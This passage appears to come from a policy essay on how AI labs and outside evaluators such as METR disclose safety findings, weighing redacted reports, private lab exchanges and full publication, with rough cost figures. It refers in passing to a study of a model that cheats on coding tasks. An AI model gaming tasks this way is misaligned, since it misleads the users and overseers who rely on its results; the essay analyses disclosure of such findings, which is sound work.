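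Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to make some cuts to protect intellectual property. In METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, the evaluators described their methods but did not publish their prompts or code. Cotra still thinks a careful reader of that report can interpret the events about as well as she can. Readers of the November assessment of Anthropic could not interpret the findings as well as its evaluators could, because the company removed most of the best evidence.

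The companies' best reply is that confidentiality lets outsiders see evidence they otherwise wouldn't. Anthropic would be unlikely to let six METR researchers use its internal tools if they could publish whatever they found. If everything had to be published, a lab might answer fewer questions or give access only to finished models. Some of what evaluators see would also help attackers if published, whether or not it has commercial value. These are good reasons to let evaluators see things they can't publish, but weaker reasons to let the company alone decide what stays hidden, especially when it benefits commercially from the decision.

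### What each channel costs

The ratings below are rough judgements about a study that contains both a warning and a method, such as the coding study.

| Channel | Leakage to rivals | Use to other labs | Use to independent scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | High: every rival gets the method | High: they can apply the method | High: they can check the evidence |
| Evaluator's redacted report | Low, unless an evaluator leaks | Low to medium: they get the warning but seldom the remedy | Medium: they get a credible conclusion and some evidence |
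| Private exchange between labs | High among members, low outside | High if members share methods, otherwise medium | None, unless members later publish |
| Labs test each other's released models and publish the results | Low: no training method changes hands | Medium: they learn about flaws in their own models | Medium to high: they can compare companies |

An evaluator's report costs a lab the least. In the study of the cheating model, a report that gave only the material in the first row of the sorting table would cost the lab $4 million, compared with $9 million if it also described the training change after six months. Without that description, rivals would have to find the change themselves, which would take them two months longer. At a million tasks a month, that could mean 320,000 more cases of cheating. The lab would save about $16 per extra case, the same as it saved per case through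 the original delay.

Private exchange could spread the training change sooner than that, even on the first day, but only among members. xAI and the Chinese developers were not among the signatories in March 2025, so their users would not benefit from a safety method shared only within the forum. Independent scientists could not check whether the change reduced the cheating or hid it, and the labs that had adopted it would have little reason to ask them to.

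Evaluators' reports could become more useful if redactions expired. Anthropic justified its redactions in November on the grounds that the information might help other developers, a reason that weakens as those developers catch up. A law could require the evaluator to file the full text with a regulator and publish the redacted evidence after, say, six months, unless the company showed that rivals still lacked the information or that it would help an attacker.
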